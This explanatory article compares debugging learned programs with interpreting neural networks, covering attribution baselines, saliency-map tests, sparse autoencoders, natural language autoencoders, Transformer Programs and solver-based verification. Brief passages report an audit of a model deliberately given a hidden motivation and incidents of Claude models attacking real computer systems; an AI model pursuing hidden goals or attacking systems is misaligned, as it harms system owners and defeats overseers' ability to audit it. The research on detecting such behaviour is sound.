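This amounts to switching the inputs from baseline to real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when input i switches. The contributions always add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. An exact calculation requires the output for every subset of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets, so practical tools estimate the values.

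For Mountain Car, the quantity to explain is the left score minus the right score, which is 1.732 × position − 39.067 × velocity + 0.521. In the failing state it is −0.150, so the program chooses right. The table divides this result between the two inputs, using two different baselines.

| Baseline state | Difference at the baseline | Contribution of position | Contribution of velocity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
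| At rest at −0.52, the bottom of the valley | −0.380 | +0.035 | +0.195 | −0.150 |
| At rest at −0.30 | +0.001 | −0.346 | +0.195 | −0.150 |

With the first baseline, both inputs favour pushing left, which doesn't explain why the policy pushed right. It pushed right because it already prefers right by 0.380 at that baseline. With the second baseline, position is clearly responsible. The arithmetic is correct both times, but only the second row points to the fault. However, −0.30 is an obvious baseline only to someone who has read the formula and seen that the position term and the constant cancel there.

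### Tests with planted bugs

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of image classifiers change when the classifiers have faults. Most of the explanations were saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that influenced the classifier's output.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should change completely. Maps from simple gradients did change. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers became random, and they still outlined the object in the picture. An edge detector would do the same without any trained network. In a related example from Rudin, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map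 of evidence that it shows a flute.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) planted several kinds of bug in neural networks to test whether attributions would reveal them. Attributions could reveal that a classifier was relying on an image's background instead of the object, but they could not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. The methods that had failed the earlier test could not distinguish a trained network from one with partly random weights. People asked to judge whether models were defective failed to identify the bad ones from the attributions and mostly went by whether the predictions looked right.

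Finding the background bug depends partly on knowing what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested explanations of networks that relied on a misleading signal the user did not know about. The explanations were poor at revealing the signal, particularly when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some attributions also indicated that a network was using a misleading signal when it was not, which could lead an engineer to try to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

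These results are strong evidence against using saliency maps to search for unknown bugs. They apply to image classifiers and to the explanation methods of the time, and they don't show that a learned program would do better. A reader could also miss a misleading condition in a 769-node decision tree. A fair comparison would plant the same fault in a neural network and a learned program and give the reader no hint.

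### Reading the network itself

Attribution methods treat the network as a box with inputs and outputs, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compare this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If this work fully succeeded, it would give engineers who use networks much of what learned programs offer from the start.

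For several years the main obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers trained a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate a network's activity into cleaner "features" they could study instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the results were disappointing by 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same network differently, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text unrelated to religion. When researchers tried using the features for practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved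 away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific problems.

More recent work suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that early models were unusually messy because of flaws in their design. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its error measure by only 2.9%.

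A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the new one are not directly comparable. Cammarata says the new figure depends on where researchers set their thresholds and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis holds up, naming the neurons is closer to naming a program's variables than to understanding the program. Every variable in the Mountain Car policy had a clear meaning, but the fault was in how nine numbers balanced. In a network with a million neurons, a fault could involve thousands of well-labelled ones.

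#### Translating activity into text

Another approach asks a language model to describe what is happening inside the network, without working out the mechanism. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first describes an activation, a list of numbers from inside the network, in English. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

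When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, this tool's descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. Anthropic also tested the tool on a model that it had deliberately given a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who had the tool but no access to the training data identified the motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though auditors with other interpretability tools did so in less than 3%.

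The descriptions can also be false. Some mention phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. An engineer can catch such a mistake by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A false sentence could score well if the second copy had learned which numbers usually go with it. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it describes.

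Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

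Lindsey also gives two reasons the work has become more urgent. Engineers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down, but newer models can solve more problems without writing any. The team also has to investigate incidents more often, including attacks by Claude models on real computer systems, to find out what led to them.

This evidence suggests that the premise about networks is too strong in one respect, because people can find real faults in a network with approximate tools if they treat the results as leads and check them. But in the foreign-language case, they traced the fault to training data, not to a faulty component that somebody could edit. And after years of work, one leading team no longer has a complete account of a network as its main goal, whereas a short program is a complete account of itself. The comparison matters little in practice for a system like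 Claude, because nobody has a readable program that could replace it.

### Programs as explanations

In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) proposed combining the two approaches by keeping the network and explaining it with a program. Their method is LIME, but the simple model g is a short program with if-statements, arithmetic and logical operators. They reasoned that many people can already read code, and that a program can express everything a linear formula or decision tree can. Their prototype makes random changes to a program and keeps the expression to fewer than eight parts.

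The resulting programs are easy to read, but they can still differ from the model they explain. In one test, Singh and colleagues used a program to explain a decision tree that predicted whether patients would return to hospital, so they could compare the program with the tree. The program was almost correct, except that it assumed the patient was alive. Nothing in the program would have alerted a reader to this omission, and if the model had been a neural network, there would have been no readable original to compare the program with.

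Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, tried to explain a whole network instead of a single decision. They trained a small network to control a car at traffic lights. In the training data, the correct action at a red light was to stop if the light was less than 60 metres away and otherwise to keep going. Their method, RICE, runs the network at every distance in steps of one metre, records where its decision changes, and gives those cases to an inductive logic programming system. The system couldn't handle the full set of cases, so they kept only the red-light ones.

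The program it found fits those cases. Paçacı and colleagues then restate the program for readers who don't know its unusual language, first as logical clauses and then as an English sentence. Working through the four versions for a red light gives these results:

| Version | 25 metres from the light | 90 metres from the light |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | stop | go |
| Synthesised program | stop | go |
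| Logical clauses | stop | stop |
| English sentence | go | stop |

The clauses compare 0.6 with the red-light signal, which is always 1.0 here, instead of with the distance. The English sentence swaps the two outcomes, so it describes a car that drives through red lights when it is close to them. These are probably slips in writing the paper, but they show how an explanation can become less accurate as it becomes easier to read. Paçacı and colleagues recommend comparing the program with the network on random inputs, which would expose a mistake in the program but not one in the English sentence, since the sentence can't be run.

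The same experiment contains a real bug that the synthesised program could not reveal, because the program covers only red lights. According to the training data, the car should stop at an amber light when it is between 10 and 80 metres away. The recorded cases show the network stopping at 9 metres and driving on at 79. A plain sweep through the inputs found both errors without an explanation of the network.

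Eberhardinger and colleagues found a subtler problem when they searched for programs that reproduce short stretches of a neural agent's recorded behaviour in a maze. To explain a decision, they trace the program's function calls and highlight the maze squares it checked. Programs from a language model often checked the square in front of the agent, which seems reasonable. Programs from two conventional search methods checked only the square at position (0, 0), in the corner of the agent's view, yet they also reproduced the agent's actions on the stretches they solved.

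Eberhardinger and colleagues conclude that the programs found by the search methods do not represent the agent's decision process. That seems right, but they could not have learned this by checking whether the programs' actions matched the agent's. They recognised the bad explanations because the reasons looked implausible, and an explanation with plausible reasons could be just as wrong about the network. A debugger could trace either kind of program perfectly, but the trace would only show why the program acted as it did.

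If the program replaces the network, there is no longer a gap between the explanation and the system making the decisions. VIPER's decision trees are also trained to imitate a network, but once a tree is playing Pong, its own rules determine the moves. Differences from the network can then affect how well the tree plays, but they don't make it a less accurate explanation of those moves.

### Google's data centres

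Google had to choose between a program and a neural policy to improve Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processors are idle, so poor assignments leave capacity unused. Google used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them, to find a better rule for ranking the machines.

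The rule it found fits on one line. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the machine with the highest score gets the job. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. The rule therefore prefers machines where the job would take similar shares of the free processors and the free memory, so that neither runs out long before the other. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would use half of its processors and hardly any of its memory.

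Google chose this rule over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for more than a year and continuously recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Because the rule also performed better, we can't tell from this choice how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

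A programmer reading the rule would find things to check. The original code names the two ratios `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, although they measure what the job would take, not what would remain. If a job requested no memory, m would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The surrounding code may well prevent that, but a reviewer can spot the possible error in a minute, while somebody testing a neural policy would have to think of trying that input.

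Google's main safeguards did not depend on anyone reading the code. Engineers tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and measurements after deployment confirmed the results. Before the rule ranks machines, Borg filters out those that can't take the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine without room. These precautions would work equally well for a neural policy. The announcement names debuggability as an advantage but gives no example of a fault found by reading the rule.

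Some of AlphaEvolve's later products are harder to follow. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes new rules for managing caches and databases. It also quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who called a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into the silicon of its next generation of AI chips.

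## What does a debugger show in a learned program?

Google's announcement about Borg included no example of a bug, but researchers have traced specific bugs through Transformer Programs, which are transformers that can be converted into Python. Their tasks are mostly small exercises, such as counting or sorting a few symbols. These make good test cases because the right answer is always known and a computer can often try every possible input.

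### A programming language for transformers

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in these exercises are single letters, digits or brackets. It keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position, and a stack of layers updates these lists. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and feed-forward networks, or MLPs, transform the information at each position separately.

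*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) turned these operations into a programming language called RASP. An attention head becomes two instructions, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected, or a copy of the value if it selected only one.

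To reverse the word "hey", each position selects the one at the opposite end. Position 0 selects position 2 and receives "y", position 1 selects itself and keeps "e", and position 2 selects position 0 and receives "h". A third instruction, `selector_width`, returns the number of positions that each position selected. In the counting task called histogram, each position selects every position with the same letter, so "hello" produces 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

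RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A programmer can therefore work out from a RASP program how many layers a transformer needs to run it. Reversing a sequence needs two layers with one head each, since the program has to find the length before it can find the opposite position. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of that size to an average accuracy of 99.9%, while transformers with one layer averaged 23.1%. But even on this simple task, the trained transformer they examined seemed to find the length differently from their program.

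*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained a transformer on examples and then converted it into a program.

### Training a transformer that converts into Python

An ordinary transformer is hard to convert because its components all write to the same lists of numbers, called the residual stream, where their outputs can overlap. Friedman and colleagues gave each component its own slots, so the stream becomes a set of named variables. It starts with `tokens` and `positions`, plus a constant, `ones`, in programs that need to count. Each component then adds a variable and never overwrites an earlier one.

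An attention head reads three of these variables, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the position receiving information with the key at other positions, and it copies the value. The head picks each variable with a one-hot gate, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. If three variables are available, the gate (0, 1, 0) picks the second.

The head also learns the condition for `select` as a predicate matrix, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. Every row contains exactly one 1, so each query value matches one key value. If several positions match, the head copies from the nearest, and if none match, it copies from a marker at the start of the sequence.

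Some heads add up the values at all matching positions instead of copying one, which lets a program count. Each MLP becomes a lookup table that reads two variables, so if each variable has eight possible values, the table has 64 entries.

In one exercise, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the program has to return the number that followed the same letter earlier. For `a1b2b2a`, the answer is 1. The learned program uses two heads. The first copies each token to the next position, so the position with the 1 also stores an "a". The second matches the final "a" with the stored "a" and copies the 1. A programmer stepping through this code could work out the method from a single example.

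Gradient descent can't switch a gate directly from one variable to another, so training starts with blends, as it does in DiPRL. Friedman and colleagues used a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives option i the weight

wᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

Here zᵢ is the option's learned score, gᵢ is random noise that makes training try different options, and τ is the temperature. Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1, including noise. At a temperature of 3, where training begins, their weights are about 0.58 and 0.42, so the head reads a mixture of two variables. At a temperature of 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. At 0.01, where training ends, the first option has almost all the weight. Gradually lowering the temperature is called annealing.

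A converter then keeps the most probable option for each choice and writes the model as Python. It turns each predicate matrix into a function with a chain of if-statements and merges branches that return the same result. `select` and `aggregate` become library functions, so a debugger can pause between any two operations.

The last step of the program remains numerical. A separate file holds the classifier weights, which determine how much each variable raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. The program adds up these contributions and returns the answer with the highest total.

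### What the programs look like

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from Weiss and colleagues, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for bracket matching and eight for the rest. The best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five tasks: reversal, histogram, sorting and two kinds of bracket matching. They scored 98.4% on double histogram, which counts, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur as often as it does. They scored 75.7% on frequency ranking, which lists the symbols from most to least common.

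A sorting program with two layers and four heads per layer was about 300 lines long, not counting the classifier weights. It was more than 99% accurate but did not use a textbook sorting method. One head checks for a 1 when working on the first two places of the answer and for a 4 when working on the third to sixth. Finding the number raises the score for putting a 1 near the start or a 4 further along. The program combines many reasonable guesses like these about where symbols usually end up.

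The format partly explains this. A person sorting in RASP would probably use the condition "less than", which matches a symbol with every smaller one. A Transformer Program can't easily express that, because each query value can match only one key value. Friedman and colleagues tried letting each query value match several key values and got similar accuracy, but the programs were harder to understand.

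They also opened a sorting program in the debugger of Visual Studio Code, a code editor. They set breakpoints, stepped through an example and found two heads working together. The pair carried a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. The debugger showed exactly what moved and where, but the researchers had to work out what the movement was for. The variable names gave little help, because a name like `attn_0_0_outputs` identifies the first head of the first layer without explaining what its output means.

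Some parts of programs trained on real text have a more obvious purpose. Friedman and colleagues trained a program to label the names of people, places and organisations in news reports. By following the largest classifier weights back through the code, they found a head that copies information about the previous word. If that word belongs to a learned group that includes "at" and "In", the program raises the current word's score for being a place. The group also contains "Saturday" and "match", so the rule is only approximately about prepositions.

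A program can also be much more complicated than its task requires. Reversing a sequence needs two layers with one head each, but the best learned program had three layers with eight heads each and 713 lines, even after automatic pruning. To find out why, Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer model to reverse sequences of up to 16 symbols. With random starting weights, it got only about 24% of tokens right. When they set its attention heads to the known solution and trained the rest, it got about 95% right. When they also chose which variables its MLP reads, two runs out of three reached 99.9%, so the format could express a short, correct program that training had failed to find.

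Friedman and colleagues questioned whether such programs are easier to understand than ordinary transformers. They argued that people can trace the flow of information and read the individual functions, but acknowledged that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive". In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues reproduced the experiments and found the 300-line sorting program hard to follow, though they said their inexperience with RASP might be part of the problem. They thought a debugger would help, but that truly understanding the program would still take a lot of effort.

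In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) changed the training and the attention heads to get shorter code. Their frequency-ranking program had 894 lines instead of 1,334, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8%. They still describe complexity as an obstacle to human understanding.

### Noticing the failures

These accuracy figures count individual tokens, which can make a program look better than it is. If a program gets each of eight tokens right 95% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 66% of the time. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) therefore also measured sequence accuracy, the share of answers in which every scored token is correct. They trained 2,160 models on the seven tasks and two kinds of addition, one of which includes hints in the form of a letter before each digit that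 marks its place in the number.

The first two columns of figures below describe the best original model for each task. The last column gives the best result after Lee and colleagues tried changes to the training.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Sequence accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% |
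| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% |

The original addition model got three-quarters of its tokens right but almost none of its sums. Even the improved model got 19 + 22 wrong, answering 31. The original sorting program had a perfect score on a sample of inputs, yet it returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 when given six copies of 3.

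Some errors appear only when a model's soft choices are turned into a program. At one point in its training, an addition model got 90.50% of sequences right while its choices were still soft, meaning that its heads could read mixtures of variables. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from it that got only 14.16% of sums right, even though they scored the program more leniently by ignoring the filler after each answer. A programmer who opened that code in a debugger would therefore be studying a different adder from the model that scored 90.50%.

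Letting training finish avoids the sudden loss at conversion, but performance can still decline during training. The same addition run ended at 56.12%. In double histogram, all five runs exceeded 99.89% while their choices were soft, but they finished at 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. The runs differed only in their random starting points.

### Seven copies of 4

The clearest bug was in the original histogram program, which had a perfect score on its sampled test. The input could contain up to seven values, each from 0 to 5. Lee and colleagues used a verifier to look for an input that would break the program, and found that the program returned 6 at every position instead of 7 when given seven copies of 4.

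In simplified form, the relevant part of the program works like this:

```
matches = select(tokens, tokens, same_value)
count   = aggregate_sum(matches, ones)
scores  = add_up_weights(count, other_variables)
answer  = labels[position_of_highest(scores)]
```

A breakpoint after the second line shows a count of 7, which is correct, so the counting code did not cause the error. The program takes `labels` from the column headings of the classifier file, which run from 1 to 6, so it had no way to output 7.

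The headings came from the training data, which contained no example with the answer 7. There are 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 possible inputs, and only six consist of seven identical values, so a random sample of 20,000 would usually miss them all. Test examples drawn the same way would probably miss them too. The verifier found the failure because it used a definition of the task that did not come from the examples.

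This diagnosis was correct but incomplete. Lee and colleagues took a second model of the same size, trained from a different random start, and ran it on every possible input. It failed on 42, including the six inputs with seven identical values. In the other 36, some value occurred six times. The missing label could not explain those failures, because the label 6 was available. Such inputs are rare, so the model probably had too few examples to learn suitable weights for them. A random test of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

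Lee and colleagues retrained the entire model from five random starts, with many more high-count training examples, rather than editing the program. All five models then answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. This check used the trained networks after their choices had become discrete, not the Python files, although the conversion is meant to preserve their behaviour exactly. It also covered only inputs of up to seven values. The new labels stop at 7, so the program would fail again on eight copies of 4.

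A trace of one retrained program shows how it now chooses 7. It counts seven 4s at each position, and another component adds those seven counts together to get 49. The two numbers contribute to the scores separately:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| The sum of the counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

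The correct count of 7 favours the answer 6, but the program still gets the right answer because the sum of the counts outweighs everything else. No programmer would count this way, and somebody reading only the first row might report a bug. The retrained model is correct on every input in its range, but its reasoning is not easy to follow.

The same remedy made sorting worse. Adding examples with many repeated values fixed the failures on inputs made of six identical values, but the average number of failures rose from 11 to about 48 out of 19,530 possible inputs. Lee and colleagues got one sorting model with no failures after about 30 exploratory retraining runs with various mixtures of examples. Of four other models trained on the same mixture as that one, one had at most one failure and another had 68.

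Trying every input works only when there are few of them. For other checks, Lee and colleagues translated the model and the task into constraints for an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy them all. They ran the Python program on any input the solver found to confirm that the answer was wrong. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on sequences of seven tokens, including the start marker. At eight tokens it had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) applies existing verification tools to programs in a related language.

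### A correct count and a wrong answer

Frequency ranking was much harder to debug. The program must list each distinct value once, from most to least common, and break ties by order of appearance. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the original program returned 4, 4, 1.

Lee and colleagues traced the second place in the answer, where 4 had appeared instead of 3. One of the program's heads counts the 4s in the input for both the first and second places. It found four of them, which is correct. They then separated the effect of this count from the rest of the score:

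| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4. The count lowers both scores, but it lowers 3's much more, so 4 wins by a wide margin.

A plausible reason is that the program uses the same count and the same weights for both answers. A high count of 4s is good evidence that the first answer should be 4 rather than 3, but poor evidence about the second, because by then the program should already have listed 4. Other parts of the program could correct for this, but they did not on this input.

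The programmer has no obvious line to change. The counting code is correct, and the classifier weights apply wherever the head produces a count, including at positions where it counts other values. Changing the weights to fix this answer could break others, as changing one constant did in the Mountain Car policy.

Lee and colleagues had also trained a larger model on more data, which had many more ties among the most common values. Its program returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input. This time the head they traced correctly counted two 3s. The rest of the program favoured 3 over 1 by 5.536, but the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.129 and raised the score for 1 by 2.142. The program therefore chose 1, with a score of 13.771. The score for 4 was 13.766, only 0.005 lower, so the new program nearly repeated the old mistake.

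The rise in sequence accuracy from 16.45% to 57.60% is hard to interpret. The second figure is the accuracy of the soft model, not the extracted program, on a test with more ties. The data, the model's size and its random start also changed, so it is impossible to say how much the extra ties helped.

The original program has 2,145 lines and the later one has 2,022, and each contains 96 learned components. Tracing a small part of the code explains one wrong answer from each program. Lee and colleagues did not work out how either program ranks values in general. They also caution that a count may affect the answer indirectly through later components, so subtracting its direct contribution does not show what the program would do without it.

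Better training might find a better program, but not necessarily a short one. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct frequency-ranking program by hand in the same format. It needs only two layers, but it relies on a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of different values. For eight tokens and six values, the table has on the order of 262,000 entries. The format makes it hard to compare the order of two positions, which takes a single `<` in ordinary Python.

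### How much the code helped

Lee and colleagues followed most of the stages of ordinary debugging to fix the histogram bug. They reproduced the failure, traced it to a missing label, found out why the label was missing, and checked their repair on every input in the range. The repair was unusual because they changed the data and replaced the whole program.

However, some stages of the debugging did not need readable code. The verifier found the failing input, and an engineer can also inspect the list of possible answers in an ordinary neural classifier. The code was mainly useful for showing that the count was already correct, which ruled out the most obvious cause. To establish that in a standard transformer, an engineer would have had to find where the network stores the count, if it stores one at all.

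Some of the largest improvements did not depend on reading the code either. Sequence accuracy on the addition task rose from 2.73% to 58.48% when Lee and colleagues changed how often the training examples used one-digit and two-digit numbers and requested more examples. They chose the new mixture by looking at failures, as engineers can with any neural network. In frequency ranking, they added the ties because earlier failures often involved them, and traced the code only later.

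For frequency ranking, the debugger worked more like feature attribution. It divided one answer's score among the things that contributed to it, although the contributions were exact and did not depend on a choice of baseline. That was enough to explain why 4 appeared twice, but not to find a repair that would prevent similar errors on other inputs.

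## Can learned programs be tested and verified?

Lee and colleagues could check their histogram program on every input because a few lines of ordinary code can compute the correct counts. Few learned programs have such a reference. People often use a learned program because they can't write down what it should do, which makes the result hard to judge.

There are two ways to judge a program without understanding it. Testing runs it on chosen inputs, and verification proves something about every input.

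### Testing

A unit test runs code on one input and compares the result with an expected answer. The five Mountain Car states from the debugging example are unit tests for the requirement to push with the motion. Testers often measure coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests runs. In all five states the policy pushes left or right, so the tests never run the line that chooses to coast. A sixth test at position 0 and velocity 0.05 runs that line, because coasting has the highest score there, at 0.500, compared with −0.967 for left and 0.466 for right.

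Full test coverage is weak evidence that a policy like this one is correct. All three scoring formulas run on every input, so a single test covers them, but the fault lay in how their numbers balanced. Coverage is more useful for a decision tree, where each test follows only one path, but it still doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many random inputs and reports any that break it. For a sorting program, the rule might be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, which the tool can check without being given the sorted lists. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers such rules from existing code. It found bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy,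 SciPy and Pandas. An inferred rule can be wrong, and the team validated the bugs by hand before reporting them.

A computer can test a program on every possible input if there are few enough of them. A program for Mountain Car takes only two numbers as input, but Gymnasium stores each in 32 bits, and the permitted ranges contain about 4 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 140 years.

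### The oracle problem

All of these methods need a test oracle. A learned policy usually has only a reward, which scores a whole run but gives no correct answer for any single decision. Someone who could specify the right action in every state could often program the policy directly instead.

Comparing a distilled program with its network, as with the Mountain Car policy, tests only how well the program copies the network. A high score can also mislead. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree for CartPole that earned the maximum reward, then tried to prove that it was stable, meaning that the cart and pole settle at their goal. Neither the tree nor the network it came from was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height.

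Testers can still check properties that any acceptable program must have. Some are invariants, which must stay true throughout a run. For example, a factory schedule must never give a machine two jobs at once, even if nobody knows the best schedule. Others are safety bounds. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues learned multiplies the gap between the target and actual engine speeds by 3.97. If the engine holds steady at 0.10 and the target is 0.40, the program asks for an acceleration of about 1.2. If the car accepts only commands between 0 and 1, a bound check would flag this, and a programmer could then check whether other code trims the value.

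A metamorphic test compares a program's answers with each other, so it can expose a wrong decision even when nobody knows the right one. CartPole allows such a test because it works the same way when left and right are exchanged. Suppose a program pushes right if w·s + b > 0 and left otherwise, where s is the list of four measurements, w holds their weights and b is a constant. In the mirrored state, all four measurements change sign, so the sum becomes −w·s + b, and the program should push the other way. If w·s is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the sums are 0.8 and 0.2, and the program pushes right both times. Unless the two pushes are equally good, one of those decisions is wrong, although the test can't show which.

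For this program, a short algebraic proof covers every possible state, which no number of tests can do. The two decisions conflict whenever w·s is closer to zero than b is, so the program treats left and right alike only if b is zero.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver, like the one Lee and colleagues used, can do this kind of reasoning for larger programs. The user has it search for an input that breaks the property. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for every input.

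Here is a made-up decision tree for a car's cruise control. It reads the gap to the car in front, in metres, and the car's own speed, in metres per second:

```
if gap <= 30:        brake
elif speed <= 15:    accelerate
elif gap <= 45:      brake
else:                accelerate
```

The property is a two-second rule. Whenever the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in two seconds, the tree must brake.

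1. Translate the program. Each path to an action becomes a set of constraints. One path to "accelerate" requires gap > 30 and speed ≤ 15, and the other requires gap > 45 and speed > 15.
2. Add the permitted inputs, which are a gap from 0 to 100 and a speed from 0 to 30.
3. Negate the property. The tree breaks the rule when gap < 2 × speed and the action is "accelerate".
4. Ask the solver whether any values satisfy all of this at once.

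On the path with speed ≤ 15, the car covers at most 30 metres in two seconds. A failure would require a gap both above and below 30 metres, so this path is safe. The other path is unsafe because, at a gap of 50 metres and a speed of 28, the tree accelerates even though the car covers 56 metres in two seconds. The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, with these values or similar ones. The programmer can run the tree on them to confirm the failure.

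Raising the second gap threshold from 45 to 60 makes this path safe too, because the car never covers more than 60 metres in two seconds. The solver now returns "unsat", which proves the property. A solver can also run out of time, which neither proves nor disproves the property.

Random testing would probably have found the original bug, since the tree breaks the rule in about 1.9% of the permitted states. A hundred random tests would catch it about 85% of the time. But if the threshold had been 59, only one state in 12,000 would fail. Ten thousand random tests would then miss every such state about 43% of the time, while the solver would find one as easily as before.

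The proof shows only that the program satisfies the rule, not that it drives well. A program that always brakes also satisfies the rule, because the rule never requires the car to move.

### VIPER's proofs

Bastani and colleagues reported these results for VIPER's trees in 2018:

| Task | Tree | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | The action stays the same under small changes to the inputs | Safe distances of 0.5 to 2.8 at five states | Just under 2.9 seconds per state |
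| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | Counterexample, then a proof after a fix | Under 5 seconds |
| CartPole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps | Proved | 1.5 seconds |
| CartPole, retrained | 3 nodes, with a formula at each leaf | The system settles at its goal | Proved for states within 0.03 of the goal | 3.9 seconds |

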